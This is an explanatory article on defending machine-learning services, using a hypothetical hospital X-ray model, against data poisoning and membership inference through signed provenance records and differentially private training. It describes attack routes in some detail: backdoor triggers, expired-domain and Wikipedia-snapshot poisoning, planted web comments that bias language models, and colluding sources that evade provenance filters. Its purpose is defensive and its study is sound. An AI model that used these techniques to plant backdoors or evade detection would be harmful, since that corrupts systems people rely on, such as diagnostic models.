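# Provenance records and differential privacy as combined defences against data poisoning and membership inference

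## What do these defences protect, and from whom?

A machine-learning service is a trained model that outsiders query over a network, usually without seeing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its training data. The training data make it vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training records to make the model behave as they want. In membership inference, an attacker uses the trained model to work out whether a given record was in its training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes poisoning as a data-to-model attack and membership inference as a model-to-data attack.

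Security advice often includes both provenance records and differentially private training. Provenance records document where datasets, programs and models came from and what people did to them. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, lists them as separate measures. Provenance tracking is the first of its ten practices, and differential privacy comes under the eighth.

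### A hospital group that sells diagnoses

Suppose a hospital group wants a model that reads chest X-rays. Each of its ten clinics sends scans, with the radiologist's diagnosis attached, to a central store. The engineers download a base model, which a supplier has already trained on general images, and continue training it on the clinics' records. They add some public images from the web for conditions that the clinics rarely see. The finished model runs on the group's own server, and other hospitals pay to send it a scan and get back an answer, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia (an example from Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, 2026).

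Data therefore enter from the clinics, from the web and, less visibly, through whatever the supplier used earlier. Customers reach the model only through the query interface, where they choose inputs and see outputs. Security researchers call this black-box access. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK* that if the group installed the model on customers' own machines, a malicious customer would have white-box access and could also read the parameters.

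The two attacks put different people at risk. Poisoning can harm the patients whom the model will diagnose, while membership inference can harm the patients whose records trained it, who may never have heard of the service.

### What a poisoner wants

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning by its goal. An attacker who wants general damage tries to make the model wrong about everything, for instance by swapping the labels "pneumonia" and "clear" on a large number of scans. Crude versions of this attack need many bad records. Ordinary accuracy monitoring usually catches the damage, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

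In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to get one or a few particular scans wrong without affecting its other results. This is harder to detect because the group's accuracy tests almost certainly do not include those scans, so the test results will look normal.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning whose effect appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Cinà and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which researchers trained a traffic-sign classifier to classify stop signs as speed limit signs whenever a yellow sticker was present. In the hospital case, the trigger might be a small mark in the corner of a scan, which makes the model report healthy lungs. The attacker must influence both the training data and the later query. The query is easy to influence when a service sells access to the model, because anyone who pays can submit a marked scan.

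Checking labels does not rule out poisoning either. In clean-label attacks, the attacker alters the image slightly and leaves a label that looks correct to a radiologist.

### How a poisoner gets in

The simplest attacker is a contributor, someone whose data the service routinely accepts. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods a mailbox with spam containing a rival's name until the filter starts discarding the rival's real messages. For the hospital group, the contributor could be one of the ten clinics, or someone who has taken over a clinic's account.

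A web publisher can poison a dataset without sending the group anything, by putting corrupted data online and waiting for someone to collect them. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, call this passive manipulation. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of their domains have expired. Whoever buys those domains decides what the next downloader receives from them. NSA and its partners estimate that buying enough control for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for one large image collection.

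Insiders already have the access they need to poison a medical model's training data. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) list radiology technicians, pathology staff, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators, none of whom would have to touch the model's code. In their hypothetical scenario, which is based on published attack experiments, an insider slips about 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million (0.025%), and the model then misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Nobody notices for years because the errors resemble familiar health disparities.

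The remaining route of attack is through the supplier of the base model. It is awkward to defend against because the model can be compromised before the group's engineers first load it, even if the clinics' own records are clean. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can poison the earlier training data or edit the parameters directly, and a direct edit leaves no poisoned record to find. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one such compromise of a medical base model could reach 50 to 200 institutions at once.

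Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list real cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. Someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which then misclassified that family. All three systems kept learning from data that strangers sent them. A hospital group that retrains occasionally on its own clinics' files is harder for strangers to poison, so insiders and suppliers are probably the more serious threats.

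### Why membership can reveal a diagnosis

Membership inference works because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on than about other records. An attacker who has a copy of someone's scan sends it to the service and checks the confidence of the answer. In the simplest attack, the attacker concludes that the scan was in the training data if the model fits it better than a chosen threshold. In stronger attacks, the attacker trains or borrows similar models to learn how confident a model would be about that scan with and without having trained on it.

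Salem and colleagues describe membership inference as a guessing game. A referee draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it. The referee then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or draw a new one from the same population. The attacker sees the record, gets access to the model and guesses where the record came from. Any success above chance is leakage.

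An attacker who already has a patient's scan can use membership inference to learn whether it was in the training set. How much this reveals about the patient depends on who else is in the training set. If the hospital group trained on everyone who had a chest X-ray, membership shows only that the person was a patient at one of ten clinics. Membership shows far more in a case given by Knolle and colleagues, where a model predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who has a person's unremarkable blood result and establishes membership learns that the person has cancer.

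Removing names from the records does not help, because the attacker matches the record itself. In *De-identification is not enough*, researchers attacked a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes and was trained on notes with identifying details removed. The attack reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member.

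Averages like this one can hide the worst cases, and for that reason researchers prefer to report two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of actual members whom the attack correctly names as members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members whom it wrongly names. Take an attacker with 1,000 scans, of which 100 were in the training data, and two possible attacks:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members named | Non-members named |
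|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 |
| Attack B | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | about 1 |

One membership inference attack can look much stronger on average than another, even though most of the people it flags as members were never in the training data. The other may find few members but usually be right about those it flags, which puts their privacy at real risk. Attacks are therefore usually judged by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Even this measure can miss individuals at risk. Knolle and colleagues found patients for whom the attack was almost perfect on models where its overall success was close to chance.

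### Provenance records as a graph

The hospital group's provenance records form a graph, with a node for each dataset, program and model and an arrow from each node to anything made from it. Ten clinic exports point to a cleaned dataset. The cleaned dataset, the web images, the base model and the training program all point to the finished model, which points to the copy on the server. A signed file called a manifest can tie each node to the exact object it represents.

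Before training, the engineers can use the graph to reject any file that has no acceptable path back to a source. After an incident, they can trace a faulty model back to the files that went into it, or list every model that used data from a clinic found to be compromised. NSA and its partners recommend keeping such records in a signed ledger that allows only additions, so that no single party can rewrite the history unnoticed.

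### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure rather than of any one model. Let M be a training procedure that uses randomness, so that two runs on the same data give different models. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

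Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Let S be the set of models that are more than 95% confident about one patient's scan, and suppose 2% of training runs without that scan produce such a model. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, at most about 5.4% of runs with the scan can do so, and an attacker who sees high confidence learns rather little. With ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing for this outcome. Vassilev and colleagues interpret δ as the probability of an accidental leak, and Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of records. The most widely used way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which clips each example's influence and adds random noise.

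The definition of differential privacy applies whether the changed record is a patient's real scan or a poisoner's forged one, which is why this privacy tool also appears in advice on defending against poisoning.

The protection depends on the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses a dataset of taxi trips as an example. If the unit is a trip, an attacker cannot tell whether a particular trip took place but may still learn roughly how often someone rides. If the unit is a person, the attacker cannot tell whether that person took a taxi at all. Using one account as the unit gives protection between these two levels, since someone who opens a new account for every trip gets little more than trip-level protection. The difference between accounts and people also matters for poisoning, because an attacker with fifty accounts counts as fifty users.

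In the hospital group, the unit could be a scan, a patient or a whole clinic. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) covers all of these, since engineers can group the data by any rule and treat each group as one unit. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with ε = 1 per record, their attack on some patients did better than the guarantee allows for a single record. This was consistent with the guarantee, which applied to each record separately, because many patients had contributed several records.

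A smaller choice is what "differ in one record" means. Some guarantees cover adding or removing a record, while others cover replacing one record with another. A replacement amounts to a removal and an addition, so it doubles ε, as *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) notes. A poisoner adds a record by inserting an extra scan and replaces one by altering an existing scan. Published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same convention and unit.

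### Where each defence acts

Provenance records determine which data may enter training, and differentially private training limits how much any admitted example can affect the model. A forged scan with flawless provenance records would pass the first defence, but the second would still limit its effect.

Provenance records help against membership inference only indirectly, because keeping them does not change the model's answers. A group that wants to protect patients rather than individual scans has to know which scans belong to the same patient, and it needs records of origin for that. Knolle and colleagues worked with a dermatology collection that had no patient identifiers, so they had to treat every image as if it came from a different person.

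| | Data poisoning | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Provenance records** | Keep out data and base models without an acceptable source; after an attack, trace the bad records and every model that used them | Show whose data went into which model, so that the group can leave out records it has no permission to use and can set the unit of privacy correctly |
| **Differentially private training** | Limit how far a small number of poisoned records can move the model, even when nobody has spotted them | Make the model's behaviour nearly the same with or without any one unit, so that its answers give little evidence of membership |

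## What does a provenance record contain, and what does it prove?

A manifest relies on two cryptographic tools, the hash and the digital signature, to tie a provenance record to its object.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel of a scan gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is also infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone who knows the right hash can therefore check a downloaded copy by hashing it and comparing the two strings.

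An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash published next to it, so the hash needs a signature. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the holder of the private key. They can identify that holder from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that the key belongs to (say) Clinic 4.

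A single hash is awkward for a very large dataset, because nobody can check any part of the data without processing all of it. A hash tree solves this. The publisher's software splits the data into chunks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. A signature on the root covers every chunk. With a million chunks, a reader can check any one of them using the signed root and about 20 other hashes.

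### A manifest for the hospital group's model

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a Microsoft design adapted from an earlier system for authenticating news images and video. The hospital group could use it as follows.

The data team starts with the cleaned dataset. VAMP computes a single hash for a small file, but splits a large one into consecutive chunks of fixed length and records their hashes in order, as a flat list rather than a tree. One signature protects the whole list. The team adds an identifier, a description of the format and the identifiers of the manifests for the ten clinic exports. It then signs the manifest and stores it inside the dataset, alongside the dataset or in a web service.

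The engineers do the same for the training program and its software packages. Once they have trained the model, they write a manifest for it that points back to everything they used. The three manifests might contain the following:

| VAMP field | Cleaned dataset | Training program | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectID | chest-scans-12 | trainer-4 | chest-model-7 |
| ObjectHash or ChunkDigest | One hash per chunk | One hash | One hash |
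| OriginManifestID | The ten clinic exports | The packages it includes | The cleaned dataset, web images, base model and training program |
| Signer | Data team | Engineers | Engineers |

The entries in the OriginManifestID row link each object back to its sources, forming the arrows of the provenance graph. Anyone with the model's manifest can follow these links to the clinic exports, provided every supplier along the way has also written manifests.

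VAMP can also write each manifest, or its hash, to a distributed ledger, a shared log that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone is weak evidence of when a manifest was signed, because the date comes from the signer's computer and an attacker may control its clock. With the ledger, an insider who swaps a dataset after an incident and signs a new manifest cannot make it appear older than the original.

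Provenance records help only if someone checks them. Before training, the engineers' software verifies the signature on every manifest, recomputes the hashes of the data and programs, and compares them with the listed values. Before using the model, the server does the same for the model file. VAMP can also check data during training. Models usually train on small groups of examples called minibatches, and VAMP can store a hash for each minibatch. Engineers who want to try several minibatch sizes need a separate set of hashes for each size.

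Stokes and colleagues assume that VAMP's operating systems, web service, manifest database and software tools are secure, as are the ledger, the protected hardware it runs on, the certificate authorities and the hash functions. They consider this reasonable because these parts, unlike most datasets, were designed with security in mind. Their paper describes a working service but no experiment in which anyone attacked it.

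VAMP also does not prove that its backpointers are accurate, because each one is only a statement by whoever signed the manifest. An engineer could list a clean dataset, train on another one and sign the result, and every hash would match. Ruling this out requires evidence about the training run, from proofs of training or secure hardware, which a later section covers.

### Signing and build records up to 2026

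Several newer systems cover parts of what VAMP proposed. For models, the main specification is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. An OMS signature file lists the hash of every file in a model's folder, including the parameters and configuration, under one signature (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The folder may include datasets, but when OMS was released in June 2025, the format had no standard place to record where training data came from. The working group planned to add one. An OMS signature identifies the files that the signer released, but not what was used to make them.

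Publishers can sign with ordinary certificates or with Sigstore, which removes the need to guard a private key for years. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how the signer logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and a certificate authority issues a single-use certificate. The signer's software then signs the file, and a public log that allows only additions records the event. The log shows who signed a file but not which download site supplied it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives the example of one signed file on two download sites, where the signatures are identical and a user cannot tell which site a copy came from.

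SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how a program is built, but not how it gets from the build system to the user. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says that an SLSA record identifies the build system and lists its instructions, parameters, environment settings and the hashes of the components it used. The levels rate how well the build process resists tampering. The original scheme had four levels, the highest of which required two-person review and builds sealed off from outside inputs. The 2023 revision has three build levels.

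A bill of materials lists a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have versions for AI that can name a model's datasets and base model. If a base model turns out to contain a backdoor, such a list helps a buyer find every product that includes that model. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the list gives a product's contents but not the process that produced it. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that these formats describe a model's lineage without giving the reader a cryptographic way to verify it.

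Sharif proposes a signed chain that starts with the training data, covers training and later changes to the model, and ends with each answer the model gives. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a more gradual path in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Organisations first sign model files, then link each model's signature to those of its sources, and finally publish structured records that software can check against a policy, such as a ban on models trained on untrusted data.

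A signature can also cover less than what actually runs. Publishers often sign only the parameters and leave out the templates that wrap a user's input, so an attacker can change a template without breaking the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack and notes that signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent it. Many operators also quantize a model, storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory, and the resulting file no longer matches the original signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the verifiability gap. CoSAI recommends that whoever converts a model sign the new version and link it to the old one.

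The user may also never check. As of July 2026, verifying a model on its way to the server was still a manual step, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). CoSAI recommends checking just before the server loads the model into memory, since an intruder could alter the file after it arrives.

### Unaltered, authentic and harmless

A valid manifest is some evidence that nobody has altered the object and that it came from the named source, though both conclusions need qualifying. It is no evidence that the content is harmless, although someone who sees the manifest may conclude that too.

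"Unaltered" means unaltered since the signer computed the hash. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise change it before publication and the signature would cover the changed version. "From the named source" means someone with access to the source's key or account signed it, so an attacker who takes over Clinic 4's account can produce signatures that pass every check.

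A valid provenance record can accompany poisoned data. Suppose a radiology technician at Clinic 4 adds a small mark to 200 scans and changes their labels before the clinic exports its data. The clinic's software then hashes and signs the poisoned export. The hashes match, the signature is valid, and the scans did come from Clinic 4. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the group can reliably trace the scans back to the clinic.

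CoSAI allows signed statements that a model has some property, such as a particular score on a test. The signature shows who vouches for the score and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the score is accurate. If a signer turns out to have lied, CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that signer less, which helps only after someone has found the lie. Even an accurate score may not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can do well on any test that lacks the trigger.

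### How far hashes protect data from the web

Web datasets are a good test of these limits because an attacker can act before or after someone records the hash. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied one attack of each kind in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes images after the dataset's maintainer has listed their web addresses, for instance by buying the expired domains mentioned earlier. Carlini and colleagues bought several such domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any poisoned images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They searched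 for evidence of real attacks and found none.

A hash stops this attack if the maintainer computes it when first collecting the image and the user's software discards any image that does not match it. A hash added years later only records the image as it was when the hash was computed, which may be after the domain changed owners.

The defence can also discard a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of those images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most such changes are benign, since websites resize and re-encode images, but requiring an exact match would discard about 62% of the images still online. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same under small visual changes, would keep more of them but would also let in poisoned images, because an attacker can craft an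 image to match a perceptual hash.

In frontrunning, the attacker acts just before a snapshot. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but people who train models use periodic copies of the site, and a bad edit that is live when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying process went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, ignoring rate limits and bans. A hash is useless here because it would match the poisoned copy. More time for review would help, and they estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a snapshot would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

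Six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. The option matters because hashes alone had achieved little before. Two older face datasets already had them, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, still had no hashes.

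In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation also cut its Wikipedia snapshots from two a month to one and deprecated the old full-content files (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The replacement files are produced from a stored table of page content (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, 2025). The 6.5% estimate relied on the timing of the old process, so it does not apply to the new files. However, the old system still produces the separate file of articles. Wikimedia said it preferred the new files for their stability, not for protection against poisoning.

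Newer attacks don't require an expired domain or good timing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who posts comments on ordinary web pages and waits for a crawler, a program that collects pages automatically. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that remove low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

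A rate of 0.13% is low, but posting comments is easy to automate. In earlier experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and at this rate an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place that many. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites and tested only one set of filters, so the true rate could be quite different.

Language models were trained on text in which 0.1% of the tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) favoured one brand over another. The largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean conversations, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

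A crawler that hashed and signed every page at collection would not have stopped this attack, because the comment was already there. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is also no trusted earlier copy of the web to compare with. Sometimes the site's owner is the poisoner. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines public tools that site owners can use to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers, and counts 151 data-poisoning actions in online discussions. A poisoned page from such a site could still have a perfect provenance record, with the right owner's signature and no alterations.

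### Inferring a model's ancestry from its behaviour

Many models have no manifest, or one that leaves out the base model. If a supplier announces that its base model had a backdoor, a company that runs hundreds of models needs to know which of them descend from it, but can't look this up if the record is missing. For such cases, researchers have developed tests that compare how two models behave, using only queries to the suspect model.

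*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one language model was derived from another. The test works because retraining a model for a new task usually changes it only a little. It sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and counts how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its ancestors. It reports a link only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links.

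*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. For each base model, it selects 40 questions that the model consistently gets wrong, preferring wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. A suspect model that repeats these mistakes is probably descended from the base model. In a test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs with the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of the unrelated pairs.

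Four earlier methods, including the test by Nikolić and colleagues, found between 7% and 19% of the related pairs in the same trial. Much of the gap between them and Stemma came from prompt format, because many comparisons gave one model plain text and the other a chat template. When both models received plain text, the best earlier method found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%. The test by Nikolić and colleagues then did slightly better than Stemma on overall ranking, with an AUC of 0.988 against 0.965.

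Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when few of the tested models descend from the compromised one. Suppose a company has 1,000 language models, of which 10 are descendants. At Stemma's rates, the test would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the 990 unrelated models, so about half of the flagged models would be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues advise against acting on a score alone.

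The errors are also unlikely to be random. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two medical models built independently may look related because they learned the same subject and so give similar answers. Heavy retraining can hide a real link. Both groups assumed that the suspect model's owner was not trying to evade the test. Stemma's questions come mainly from one public set, so an owner who knew this could change how the model answers such questions.

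These two tests are for language models, but the hospital group's X-ray model is a classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe older methods for classifiers. These methods give both models inputs close to the boundary between two labels and check whether the models label them the same way. A positive result in any of these tests is evidence that one model derives from the other, but it does not identify the training data or show whether the derived model kept the original's backdoor.

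## How can provenance records find and remove poisoned data?

Provenance records show which scans came from the same clinic, machine or account, but not whether a scan is harmless. A poisoner usually controls only a few sources, so the poisoned scans tend to come from the same places. Engineers can group the training data by source and test each group before training the final model. If an attack still succeeds, they can trace it to particular scans and use the provenance records to look up who supplied them.

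### Testing one source at a time

The clearest method of the first kind is a filter that Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM published in 2017 in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. The filter divides the training data into segments, each containing all the records that share a provenance value, such as one device or one account. It then tests whether the model performs better without each segment.

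The simpler version needs a trusted set, meaning records that someone has checked or that came from a tightly controlled source. For the hospital group, this could be a few hundred scans that two senior radiologists have reviewed. The engineers train one model on all the clinics' data and another on everything except Clinic 1's, then test both on the trusted scans. If the model without Clinic 1's data is more accurate, they drop that data permanently. They then repeat the test for each remaining clinic in turn.

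An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests individual records by comparing models trained with and without each one. One record among thousands barely changes a model, so its effect is hard to tell from chance. Testing a whole segment, such as all the records from one clinic, combines the effects of its poisoned records. It also takes far fewer training runs, since testing ten clinics takes roughly ten extra runs, while RONI needs at least one per record.

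### Filtering without trusted data

If nobody has checked any of the data, the engineers can randomly split each segment in two and use one half for training and the other for evaluation. But a compromised source then supplies some of the evaluation data too, and can make its own poisoned data look useful. The second version of the filter therefore excludes each source's data from the evaluation set while testing that source. It can do this only because the provenance records link the two halves.

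Baracaldo and colleagues show why this matters with logistic regression, a simple model that here predicts a label of 0 or 1 from a single number, x. They generated 200 legitimate records, labelled mostly 0 for negative x and mostly 1 for positive x, so the correct boundary was at 0. A compromised source then added 10 records at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all falsely labelled 0. These moved the model's boundary from −0.20 to 2.84.

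Removing the source was right, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% when the researchers removed it only from the training data. The evaluation data still contained poisoned records at x = 1, falsely labelled 0. The poisoned model's predictions of 0 for these records therefore counted as correct, while the repaired model's predictions of 1 counted as errors. When the researchers removed the source from both datasets, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the filter caught the source.

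### Results on simulated devices

The main experiments tested the version with trusted data on support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. The records came from simulated devices. Compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest ones sent only good data, which makes the two unusually easy to separate.

In the first attack, the attacker flipped the labels of synthetic records and moved their features towards the other class. With two compromised devices and ten honest ones, the filter needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and was close to perfect with 280. In the second attack, the attacker computed damaging images for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 0s. The filter already helped with 90 trusted records and was nearly perfect with 150. However, the classifier had only 120 training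 records, so the trusted set was about as large as the data it was used to check, and anyone with that much clean data could train on it instead.

Baracaldo and colleagues also compared the filter with calibrated RONI, a version that first measures how much known good records usually change the model. These are some of their accuracy results for the first attack:

| Records per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Source filter | Calibrated RONI | All poison removed |
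|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 93.0% |

With 10 records per device and 20% of devices compromised, the undefended model was no better than guessing, and the filter recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 50 records per device and 10% compromised, the filter did slightly worse than no defence.

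False alarms explain the worse result. This version drops a source if removing it improves accuracy on the trusted set by any amount. If that set has 300 records, one extra correct answer is enough to drop an honest device, and the model then loses all 50 of that device's good records. When the attack is weak, as it was here, removing the poison helps only a little, so a few such mistakes can outweigh the benefit. RONI discards individual records, so each of its mistakes does much less harm.

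The group's follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, adds a calibration step. The researchers trained with and without one segment's worth of trusted data and recorded the difference in accuracy. They repeated this 20 times, then flagged a source only if dropping it improved accuracy by more than the average difference plus one standard deviation. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about one honest source in six would still exceed that threshold, or one or two of the hospital group's ten clinics. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest clinics but miss more poisoned data.

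### How an attacker can get past the filter

The filter needs source labels that the attacker cannot forge, and signed manifests help provide them. Someone who steals Clinic 4's password can still submit poisoned data, but it is labelled as Clinic 4's, so the filter tests it as one group. An attacker who can submit data under several clinics' names could spread the poisoned data across all of them.

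Real sources also mix good and bad data. If a technician alters 200 of a clinic's 20,000 scans, dropping the clinic also removes 19,800 good scans, and the model may well get worse. A finer grouping might isolate the technician's work. IBM's patent application, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (2020), lists other values to group by, including the annotator, the device's firmware version and location, and the time of collection. But smaller groups have smaller effects on the model, which are harder to tell from chance.

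How many compromised sources the filter can handle depends on whether trusted data is available. In the follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues found that with 300 trusted records, the filter still improved the model when 70% of devices were compromised. Without trusted data, it stopped helping once 25% of the data was poisoned.

Compromised sources can also make each other harder to detect. In an example from the follow-up, device A added 40 false records at x = 5 and device B added 40 at x = 2.5, which moved the boundary to 4.54. Removing A moved the boundary back towards zero, but then B's false records in the evaluation data counted as errors. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so A's data looked legitimate. B can use a similar method to make a legitimate device's data look poisoned. The proposed remedy is to recheck every other source whenever the filter catches one, since the filter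 can still detect B from B's own data. For k sources, this raises the number of training runs from roughly k to roughly k², or from about 10 to about 100 for the hospital group.

Cheap accounts make the problem worse. If an attacker spreads the same poison over 1,000 free accounts, removing any one of them leaves 999 copies and changes almost nothing. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in an idealised setting, removing one data owner at a time can fail completely when just two owners hold the same poison. The group should therefore sort data by something hard to fake, such as a hospital's licence, rather than by login.

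Finally, the filter can miss a backdoor because it looks for sources that lower overall accuracy, and a backdoor is designed not to lower it. In the earlier example, a technician marked 200 of Clinic 4's scans. The trusted scans don't have this mark, so testing the model on them would not reveal the backdoor. Dropping Clinic 4 would lose thousands of useful scans and probably lower measured accuracy, so the filter would keep the clinic. The engineers could test for the backdoor directly if they had a marked scan, but before an attack they have no reason to know what the mark looks like.

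### Tracing an attack after it happens

Engineers can use a successful attack to find the poisoned records. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single input that the attacker got the model to misclassify and works back to the training records responsible. Engineers can use this method without knowing what kind of poisoning took place.

The method first estimates how each training record affected the model's parameters and sorts the records into two clusters with similar effects. It then makes the model approximately forget one cluster, by training it to give uninformative answers on those records while keeping its answers on the rest. If the attack still works at least as well as before, the cluster is probably clean and the method rules it out. The method splits the remaining records again and repeats the test until it can't rule out any more.

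The test can catch backdoors because it measures whether the attack still works rather than overall accuracy. In one experiment, Shan and colleagues measured the model's loss on the attack input, which is low when the model confidently gives the attacker's chosen label. The loss was 0.09 for the poisoned model, 0.02 after the model forgot an unpoisoned cluster, and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one.

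Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned records, and at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned. One attack was a face-recognition backdoor triggered by an ordinary pair of glasses. Most traces took between a few minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

Shan and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who tried to hide poisoned records by making them resemble good ones. This weakened the attack much faster than it weakened the tracing. In one face-recognition test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the method still found 96.7% of the poisoned records.

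The result is a list of flagged scans, and the hospital group needs its provenance records to trace the source of the poisoning. If all the flagged scans came from Clinic 4 in one week, the engineers can start their search there. If they came from every clinic but passed through the same server, someone may have broken into the server. The method also needs the full training data, so it can't help if the group has deleted the scans. It doesn't cover direct edits to the model's parameters either.

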